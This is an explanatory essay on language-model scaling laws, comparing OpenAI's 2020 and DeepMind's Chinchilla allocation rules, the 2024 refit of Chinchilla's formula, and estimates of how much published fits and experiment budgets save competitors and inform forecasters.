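# Published scaling-law fits and hyperparameter rules: what they save rivals and what they tell forecasters

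## What a published fit contains and how to count the experiments it saves

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes and use to predict the results of larger runs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. Related formulas give the learning rate (the size of each update to the model) and the batch size (the amount of data used for each update). Both are hyperparameters, settings that developers choose before training begins.

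Since 2020 some developers have published such formulas, with varying amounts of supporting evidence, while others have kept theirs secret. A published formula may spare a competitor some experiments. It may also help people who forecast AI progress, because the curve used to plan a training run also describes how performance improves with scale. The number of experiments saved depends heavily on whether the competitor is a frontier rival, meaning a leading laboratory that already runs its own scaling experiments, or a newcomer, meaning a team that doesn't, such as a university group, a startup or a national project that can afford one serious training run and little else.

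### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually followed, so lower is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%.

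Three quantities largely determine the cost of reaching a given loss. Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens (D) measure the training text. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the training run performs, and a simple approximation links the three:

C = 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The approximation leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. For models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, N must include only the active ones.

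Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20, FLOP. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars by dividing the FLOP by the speed a chip achieves in practice and multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They assume a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a utilization of 15% to 35% of that peak during ordinary training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, training the small model above takes about 135 chip-hours and costs about $270. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million.

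*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, links ever larger training runs to higher capabilities and so to higher risks to society. Denain and Wu point out that public discussion of such thresholds usually covers only the final training run and not the experiments before it.

### Why developers fit formulas to small runs

A developer can usually afford a flagship run only once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, 70,000 chips running for 120 days would cost about $400 million. A team that learns after four months that its model was too large for its data would have to spend heavily to start again. It also cannot search for good settings at full size, because trying five learning rates would take five flagship runs.

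Developers therefore run a sweep, a set of training runs on small models that vary one or more settings. They note which settings gave the lowest loss at each size, fit a curve through those points and extend it to the size they intend to build. Epoch AI says the experiments that prepare for a final run are commonly called "derisking runs". An Anthropic researcher interviewed for *Turning compute into intelligence*, published in the investor newsletter Air Street Press, described a similar process. Experiments that pass a cost-benefit test, the researcher said, go to the people deciding on the big training runs, who want to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute.

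Extending the curve is reasonable because loss tends to fall smoothly with scale. The usual form, which the blogger stevenc81 sets out in *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question*, is

L = a · x^(−p)

where x is model size, data or compute, and p is the fitted exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. For model size, researchers at OpenAI measured an exponent of about 0.076 in 2020, so that ten times more parameters lowered the loss by about 16%. Many later fits add a constant E, the irreducible loss, for the part of the error that no amount of scaling removes.

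A small error in the exponent causes a larger error in the predicted loss the further a team extrapolates. If the true exponent is 0.070 and a team fits 0.076, its formula will predict a loss about 4% too low after a thousandfold increase in parameters. To reach the predicted loss, the team would have to build a model 1.8 times as large as planned. This is one reason laboratories spend money on many careful small runs, and why another team takes a risk when it borrows the resulting fit.

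### Four kinds of disclosure

Publications about scaling vary in what they disclose, so it helps to consider the functional form, the fitted numbers, the method and the run-level data separately.

The functional form is the shape of the equation: which quantities enter it and how they combine. The best-known example, from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where the loss depends separately on parameters and tokens. The form spares a reader the search among candidate equations. It leaves five unknown numbers (E, A, B, α and β), and a team that knows only the form still has to pay for the runs that pin them down. A frontier rival with hundreds of old runs on file can fit the new form to them for almost nothing.

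Fitted numbers are the values of those constants, or of the constants in a hyperparameter rule such as "learning rate = k · C^(−q)". In 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published formulas with fitted numbers for learning rate and batch size. A newcomer can put its compute budget into such formulas and calculate its settings without running any experiments. But the values depend on the publisher's data, architecture and optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters). They also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because the loss is an average per token.

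A published formula's portability is how well it holds for another team. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that scaling laws have stayed portable as training practice changed because they treat compute as an abstract quantity that leaves out most implementation details. This argument concerns the general law of diminishing returns. A newcomer that copies a learning rate also needs the formula's constants to carry over, and those can change even when the general law still holds.

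The method is a third kind of disclosure. It includes the range of model sizes, the number of runs, how the learning rate declines during each run, and the procedure for choosing the best settings and fitting the curve. A published method saves little compute directly, since its users still have to train the models. But it can prevent a badly designed sweep, and unlike the fitted numbers, it works on a different architecture or dataset. It is useful to a frontier rival if it reaches the same accuracy with fewer runs than the rival's own procedure.

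Run-level data are the settings and results of every run behind the fit. Outsiders can use them to calculate error bars, drop doubtful runs or try another functional form, all of which matter to forecasters. The data can also show how much the loss rises at twice the best learning rate, which a formula for the best rate leaves out. A newcomer can then see whether a mistake would waste 1% of its compute or half.

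### Counting the benefit to a rival

Laboratories at the frontier do behave as if information about their research helped competitors. When the evaluation organization METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details it took out might speed up the work of its competitors. That reason covers research information in general and gives no weight to scaling fits in particular. Valuing a fit takes a count of what a rival would otherwise have spent:

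benefit = (p × S) − K + W

S is the compute that the rival would have used for its own sweep without the publication. S is multiplied by p, the chance that the result is portable, because a rival that finds the formula unsuitable still has to run the sweep. K is the compute used to check the result, typically with a few small runs at and around the recommended settings. W is the compute that the rival avoids wasting on a badly configured large run.

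S and W partly overlap, so counting both at full value would count the same protection twice. If a team would have run a thorough sweep, a published fit saves the cost of that sweep, but W is close to zero because the sweep would already have protected the large run. If the team could never have afforded the sweep, S is zero and the whole benefit lies in W.

The numbers in the following table are invented, and serve only to show how the count works.

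| Invented figures | Newcomer | Frontier rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the planned large run | $10 million | $500 million |
| Sweep otherwise needed (S) | $1 million | $25 million |
| Chance of portability (p) | 50% | 10% |
| Cost of checking (K) | $0.1 million | $2 million |
| Waste avoided on the large run (W) | $0.2 million | $0 |
| Benefit | $0.6 million | $0.5 million |
| Benefit as a share of the large run | 6% | 0.1% |

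The newcomer's W also rests on the assumption that its own inexperienced sweep would leave a 30% chance of a configuration that wastes a fifth of the large run, a $2 million loss. A portable formula would lower that chance to 10%, but the formula is portable only half the time, so the average chance is 20%. Reducing the chance of a $2 million loss from 30% to 20% is worth $0.2 million.

The two benefits are nearly equal in dollars, but relative to the cost of the run each team is planning, the newcomer's is sixty times as large. Portability accounts for much of the difference. A newcomer can adopt the publisher's architecture, optimizer and data recipe to make the formula fit, while a frontier rival would have to give up the design that the formula was supposed to serve. Checking the formula also costs the frontier rival more, because it needs more than a handful of tiny runs before committing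 $500 million. In this example, the frontier rival's benefit disappears once p drops to 8%.

Sweeps also take calendar time, which their dollar cost leaves out. At $2 per chip-hour, the newcomer's sweep takes 500,000 chip-hours, or about ten days on 2,000 rented chips. The frontier rival's sweep takes 12.5 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Much of that capacity serves customers, but a tenth of it would finish the sweep in about three days.

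### How much laboratories spend on experiments

The budget for experiments sets an upper limit on S, and Epoch AI has made the most useful public estimates of that budget. For 2024, press reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brought research compute to $2 billion and the total for research and development (R&D) to $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to spring 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the video model Sora Turbo. Those runs cost roughly a tenth of the $5 billion.

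The estimate is rough because the spending reports are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year, and because the two-year assumption is a guess. The final runs would make up about 12% of the total if we assumed one year and about 8% if we assumed three, so the guess has little effect on the conclusion.

Denain and Wu extended the comparison to two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the final runs.

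| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |

These are shares of spending. Experiments would make up a smaller share of FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experimental work, whether between runs or after failed jobs. MiniMax's figure also depends on an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Excluding the whole Hailuo family from the final runs lowers their share to about 12%, but this understates the true share because the total still includes spending on Hailuo.

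If published knowledge replaced a large part of experimentation, companies behind the frontier should spend relatively less on experiments and more on final runs. Denain and Wu found that spending at MiniMax fits this prediction but spending at Z.ai does not, and they draw no firm conclusion because they have only three companies and wide error bars. Even a clear pattern would be weak evidence about scaling laws in particular, because followers can also learn from rumors, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

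The two Chinese companies fall somewhere between the newcomer and the frontier rival. Epoch AI describes companies in their position as "compute-poor" and calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. But each spent more than $100 million in a year on things other than final runs, which is ample for running their own scaling experiments, so a published formula would really save a sweep only for smaller teams.

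Spending at the frontier has grown quickly. OpenAI's R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, Downing reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Less than a third of that went to serving customers and more than half went to R&D. Anthropic's R&D compute for those six months therefore came to more than $4.45 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI spent in all of 2024. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

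Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how the company allocated compute during one week in July 2026. About 6% of the compute for AI R&D went to safety research, or about 12% counting only AI-based R&D work, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic calls the figures conservative because they leave out work that serves both safety and capabilities. The figures divide compute by purpose, so they give information about priorities but don't help separate experiments from final runs.

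The size of Anthropic's models gives an indirect hint. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At the chip speed and price used earlier, a run of that size costs about $225 million, or 5% of the minimum R&D figure for the first half of the year. The real cost could be several times higher, because Anthropic also uses other chips and because utilization is lower during the reinforcement learning that follows ordinary training. Still, it would take many such runs to use up most of the budget.

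None of these figures separates sweeps over model size, data and hyperparameters from other experiments. Epoch AI's remainder for OpenAI includes scaling experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and other work. Scaling experiments also include training models of several sizes to test whether a new architecture, optimizer or data mixture keeps its advantage as models grow. A published allocation rule or learning-rate formula does not replace those tests.

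A rough calculation can suggest the order of magnitude. Suppose a sweep consists of 100 runs that average a thousandth of the flagship's compute. Together they cost a tenth as much as the flagship. For a model on the scale of GPT-4.5, that is about $40 million, less than 1% of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside its final runs in 2024. A lab that repeated the sweep ten times in a year, after each large change to its architecture or data, would reach about 9%. So a range of 1% to 10% seems plausible for a frontier lab, though it rests on assumed run counts and not on any company's accounts. MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million in total, so a tenth of that would be roughly $3 million, or 3% of what the company spent on everything else.

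## The Kaplan and Chinchilla allocation rules

The best-known published fits give rules for splitting a compute budget between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Training compute is about 6ND, so a team with a fixed budget must halve the amount of text to double the size of its model. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats this allocation problem as central to scaling laws. OpenAI published one answer in 2020, and DeepMind published a very different one in 2022. In the years between, several companies built models that were much too large for the text they trained them on.

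### OpenAI's rule of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size and the matching number of tokens grow with compute as

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Under this rule, a team with ten times as much compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. With a thousand times as much compute, the model should be 155 times as large and trained on 6.5 times as many tokens.

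Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that large models learn more from each token, so it is more efficient to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off. They also fitted the loss as the sum of two terms, one that falls with model size (exponent 0.076) and one that falls with the number of updates (exponent 0.76). The second term shrinks quickly, so most additional compute should go into size. They expected the number of updates to grow only as C^0.03, with nearly all of the additional text going into larger batches. That was convenient for anyone with many chips, because chips can process a large batch in parallel, while updates must happen one after another.

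The experiments were small by today's standards. A typical run made 250,000 updates on about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters this way takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost roughly $2,700 at the chip speed and price used in the previous section.

OpenAI then trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and other developers followed. AI21 Labs built Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters and DeepMind built Gopher with 280 billion, both on about 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia trained MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on only 270 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trace this pattern to the OpenAI paper and to GPT-3's training setup.

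### DeepMind's three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question with over 400 training runs. They trained models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. They estimated the exponents in three ways.

One approach used whole training curves. The researchers trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times with planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. In every run the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, falling smoothly to a tenth of its peak by the planned end. The researchers smoothed and interpolated the loss curves to estimate the loss at any amount of compute. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size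 and token count. Power laws fitted to these points showed both parameters and tokens growing with compute with an exponent of 0.50.

In another approach, the team chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving larger models fewer tokens to keep total compute fixed. At each budget, final loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve called an IsoFLOP profile. Loss rises at one end because the models are too small to make full use of the text, and at the other because the models see too little of it. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget and fitted a power law to the nine points. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

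The remaining approach fitted the formula introduced in the previous section to the final losses of all these runs. In that formula E is the unpredictability of the text itself, A/N^α is the additional loss from a limited model and B/D^β is the additional loss from limited training. The fitting program adjusts the five constants until predicted and measured losses agree as closely as possible, using an error measure, the Huber loss, that limits the influence of outliers. The published result was

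L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Minimizing this loss for a fixed budget C = 6ND gives the allocation directly:

N = G · (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(1−a)

where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues reported exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

All three estimates imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a team with a hundred times more compute should use about ten times as many of each. The researchers also repeated the fixed-budget analysis on the public web dataset C4 and on computer code from GitHub, and found model-size exponents of 0.50 for C4 and 0.53 for GitHub. This is good evidence that the result holds across datasets, although all the experiments used the same tokenizer.

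If the 400 runs averaged 10^21 FLOP, a guess within the range of the fixed budgets, they took 4 × 10^23 FLOP in total. That is about two thirds of the compute for a model of Gopher's class, and would cost about $0.9 million at the earlier chip price.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested its new rule at two scales. At 10^21 FLOP, the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under OpenAI's rule and 2.86 billion under DeepMind's. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, using the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width for both. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

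Hoffmann et al. ran their large test with Gopher's compute budget, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Their estimates of the best model size for that budget ranged from 40 billion to 70 billion parameters. They chose the upper end, citing the available data and computational efficiency, and trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

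Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, they scored 65.1% and 54.4%. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. DeepMind passed the second figure in March 2022 with no more compute than it had used to train Gopher, so a forecast based only on growth in compute would have missed the improvement.

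The comparison does not fully isolate the allocation rule, because DeepMind also changed the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and adjusted the tokenizer and data mix. The new optimizer setup clearly beat the old one in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which made its training data more likely to include test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on its language modeling results than on MMLU and BIG-bench. The test at 10^21 FLOP is much smaller but better controlled, and it favors the same rule.

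### Why OpenAI's exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference on OpenAI's learning-rate schedule. OpenAI had trained all of its models on the same schedule, which lasted about 130 billion tokens, and had used losses from partway through as the results of shorter training. After 10 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there. This made short training look worse than it was. The distortion is greatest at small budgets, where it makes a smaller model trained for longer look like the best choice, and it disappears as runs approach the full 130 billion tokens. The estimated best model size is therefore too small at small budgets and correct at large ones, which makes the fitted line of model size against budget too steep.

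Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to the way OpenAI counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. OpenAI left these embedding parameters out of N because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. But embeddings make up most of a very small model's parameters. With OpenAI's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with two layers and a width of 128 has about 6.4 million embedding parameters and 0.4 million others. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, near the top of OpenAI's range, embeddings add only about 5%. The larger model has 228 times as many parameters in total, but 3,750 times as many by OpenAI's count.

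A simplified case shows how this changes the exponent. Suppose that the correct rule is to scale tokens in proportion to total parameters, and that models grow deeper as they grow wider. Embedding parameters are then proportional to width, and all other parameters to the cube of width. In a tiny model nearly all parameters are embeddings, so the right number of tokens is also proportional to width. Compute, counted without embeddings, grows as width cubed times width, or width to the fourth power. Model size, counted the same way, grows as width cubed, which is compute to the power 3/4. So a researcher who studied only tiny models would measure an exponent of 0.75 even though the true exponent was 0.50. OpenAI's models ranged from tiny ones to some where embeddings hardly mattered, so other causes may also have contributed to the exponent it measured.

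Porian, Wortsman and colleagues looked for those causes by experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced OpenAI's result on two public datasets, then made three corrections to its setup and obtained excellent agreement with DeepMind's result.

The first was to count the compute in the model's last layer, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This overlaps with Pearce and Song's explanation, since the last layer also grows with the vocabulary.

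Another correction concerned warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. A model with fewer than 79 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter as DeepMind later did with Chinchilla, would finish training before the warmup ended. The long warmup therefore made small models appear to need more text than they did.

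Porian and colleagues also tuned the optimizer separately for each scale. OpenAI used a batch of about half a million tokens for most runs, so a model with 10 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens would get only about 380 updates. OpenAI knew that this batch was inefficient for small runs, and correcting for it lowered its measured exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

With these changes in place, Porian and colleagues found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential to DeepMind's rule, contrary to what Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed. This can be reconciled with DeepMind's finding that loss was clearly higher when a schedule overshot the actual length of training by more than 25%. If a badly matched schedule raises the loss by a similar amount for models of different sizes, the best model size doesn't change. The controlled experiments are better evidence than DeepMind's conjecture,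 so warmup, tuning and the counting of vocabulary-sized layers probably account for most of the error.

### Whether anyone knew before 2022

In 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimization at OpenAI when the company was building these models, argued in a blog post that the 2020 law was wrong because of a bug. According to a sensational Chinese account, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, the bug was combining a fixed token count with a schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero. Training curves flatten as the learning rate falls, and researchers took the flattening as a sign that more data would not help. Almeida also pointed to the OpenAI paper's statement that results at convergence were largely independent of the schedule, which held for a fixed number of tokens but not for the unlimited data that the law was meant to describe.

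This is close to the explanation DeepMind gave in 2022, but experiments by Porian and colleagues are evidence that it wasn't the main cause. Wallstreetcn adds that the shared budget left OpenAI's larger models with too little data, but the numbers of parameters and tokens don't support this. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and 131 billion tokens gets 87 tokens per parameter, over four times Chinchilla's ratio. However, the dataset held only 23 billion distinct tokens, so training would have gone through it nearly six times.

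Nothing in Almeida's account suggests that OpenAI knew of the error and kept quiet. Some people, including Almeida, vaguely sensed that something was wrong, but Almeida did not find the problem while at the company. The models of the period also suggest that laboratories did not know the better rule. DeepMind, for example, would hardly have trained Gopher, with its 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens if it had known. The only evidence of a private head start is that DeepMind must have known its own result for some months before publishing, because it had to train Chinchilla first.

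OpenAI's rule harmed the competitors that followed it, because W, the waste avoided on the large run, was negative for them.

### The 2024 refit

DeepMind's paper also had an error. Its parametric formula gave a noticeably different answer from its other two approaches, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have DeepMind's data from individual training runs, but DeepMind's paper included a chart with a dot for each model, placed by size and training compute and colored by loss.

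They downloaded the paper and converted the chart to SVG, a format that stores every dot as a position and a color. The labels and tick marks on the axes let them convert positions into parameters and FLOP. They then matched each dot's color to the chart's color scale, which had 256 shades, and so recovered losses to within about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs. They set aside five with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

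L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Two mistakes explained most of the difference from DeepMind's version. First, DeepMind rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded value in comments in the paper's source files. Second, the fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them. This made the numbers smaller, so the program stopped before it had found the best values, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed.

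The early stop also made the error bars far too narrow. DeepMind estimated its uncertainty by repeating the fit on random subsets of the runs, but each repetition stopped near its starting point, so the answers hardly varied. The published range for the model-size exponent was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate of 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02, agrees with DeepMind's other two approaches.

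The corrected formula, which required no training compute to fit, also changes long-range predictions. With DeepMind's unrounded constants, the best model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have a loss of about 1.79. In the refit, the irreducible loss is 1.82, so no amount of compute would reach 1.79 on the same data. A forecaster who relied on the original formula would have overestimated how much scale could reduce the loss.

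Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, warn that the choice of equation, training setup and optimization method can each change a fitted law, including the tokens per parameter it implies. Such choices led to errors in both allocation rules. OpenAI's error came mostly from its training setup and its definition of N, while DeepMind's came from how it optimized the fit.

### One budget, several answers

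Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP shows how much these errors matter. Dividing it by 6 gives 9.6 × 10^22, the product of parameters and tokens.

With DeepMind's rounded constants, a = 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28) = 0.452. The ratio αA/βB is (0.34 × 406.4)/(0.28 × 410.7) = 1.20, and raising it to the power 1/0.62 gives G = 1.34. The best model size is 1.34 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.452, or about 32 billion parameters. Dividing 9.6 × 10^22 by that parameter count gives 3.0 trillion tokens.

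With the refit, a = 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.513. The ratio αA/βB is (0.3478 × 482.01)/(0.3658 × 2085.43) = 0.220, and raising it to the power 1/0.7136 gives G = 0.120. The best model then has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens.

The table adds the other estimates for the same budget. The estimate for OpenAI's rule extrapolates from 4.68 billion parameters at 10^21 FLOP with an exponent of 0.73, and the estimate for the fixed-budget approach interpolates between values DeepMind published.

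| Basis for the allocation | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule | 485 billion | 0.2 trillion | 0.4 |
| DeepMind, training curves | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| DeepMind, fixed budgets | 61 billion | 1.6 trillion | 25 |
| DeepMind's formula, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| DeepMind's formula, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
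| Refit of the formula | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Chinchilla as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

A newcomer who copied the rounded formula in 2022 would have built a model less than half the size of the one DeepMind trained. DeepMind's table of recommended budgets for this formula also contains a misprint. It lists 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens, but 6ND is ten times that.

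The mistake would have done less harm than it seems, because loss rises slowly as the split moves away from the best one. Under the refit, 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens give a loss of 1.981, against 1.974 for the best split. An optimal split could reach 1.981 with about 80% of the budget, so the newcomer would have wasted about a fifth of its compute. However, its model would have needed less than half as much compute to run as the optimal one.

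A frontier laboratory has good reason to run its own sweep even though the formula is public, because at its scale smaller errors are worth correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP and above. The refit's central estimate at 10^26 FLOP is about 16. If that is right, a team that chose 40 would waste about 7% of its compute, and a team that chose 4 about 16%. On a run costing $225 million, the figure estimated earlier for 10^26 FLOP, the losses would be about $16 million and $36 million.

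### What the correction was worth

Researchers measure a better method by its compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a multiplier of 1.75 to 4 for moving from OpenAI's allocation rule to DeepMind's.

The refit predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, which a run that split its compute optimally between parameters and tokens could reach with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 6ND formula, training Gopher's 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, so the multiplier is about 2. The same calculation gives the following rough figures for other models, ignoring differences in data, tokenizer and architecture.

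| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute multiplier from a better split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.0 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 2.9 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.0 |

A team that followed OpenAI's rule exactly would have lost only about 10% at 10^21 FLOP, but at Gopher's budget the multiplier is 3.4, because the rule diverges from Chinchilla's as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) also found that the gain increases with scale.

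These multipliers make Chinchilla the strongest case for the view that published scaling laws help competitors, including those at the frontier. A frontier rival can run its own sweep and still choose the wrong rule for its large run, as OpenAI did. A company about to spend $100 million on a model that divided compute between parameters and data as Gopher did could have read DeepMind's paper and reached the same loss for about $50 million.

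To get most of that benefit, a rival needed to learn only that parameters and tokens should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Little of it came from the fitted constants, which were partly wrong, or from saving the cost of DeepMind's 400 runs, perhaps $1 million at today's prices. A rival that knew the rule could have repeated DeepMind's comparison at 10^21 FLOP with two training runs, for about $4,500 at the same prices. Any laboratory could have run this experiment from 2020 on, but none is known to have acted on it before DeepMind did. Once the result was public, Google reran the analysis for its PaLM 2 model and also found roughly equal growth, according to Besiroglu and colleagues.

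### Smaller models, trained for longer

DeepMind's rule minimizes the loss for a given training budget and ignores what happens afterwards. A developer also pays every time the model processes a token for a user, which takes about 2N FLOP. If the model will process T tokens over its lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NT

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana and Frankle (2023) minimized this total for a chosen loss. A smaller model needs more training text to reach the same loss, but each later use takes less compute. The more demand a developer expects, the smaller its model should be and the further its training should go beyond 20 tokens per parameter.

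The following allocations illustrate the trade-off. Under the refit, they all have the same predicted loss as the optimal model at Gopher's budget.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.0 |
| 35 billion | 3.5 trillion | 101 | 1.3 |
| 20 billion | 15.4 trillion | 772 | 3.2 |

Halving the model raises the training compute by about 29%, or 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and saves about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP on each token served. The smaller model uses less total compute once it has served about 2.3 trillion tokens, which would take a little over three weeks at 100 billion tokens a day. Training compute rises quickly if the model shrinks further, and below about 11 billion parameters the formula predicts that no amount of training text would make up for the smaller size. These figures apply the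 formula well outside the allocations that matter most for its fit, so the last row in particular is only a rough guide.

Developers have gone far in this direction. In 2024, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering process more tokens per request, which strengthens the case for small models.

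The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has therefore lost most of its value as a recipe for commercial models. The loss formula remains more useful, because a developer needs something like it to calculate how much additional training a smaller model requires. A newcomer can get a first estimate from the refit, and moderate errors in that estimate do little harm because loss changes slowly near the optimum. A frontier rival will want constants fitted to its own data and architecture, and can use the form of DeepMind's equation and its method of comparing models at fixed compute budgets to find them.

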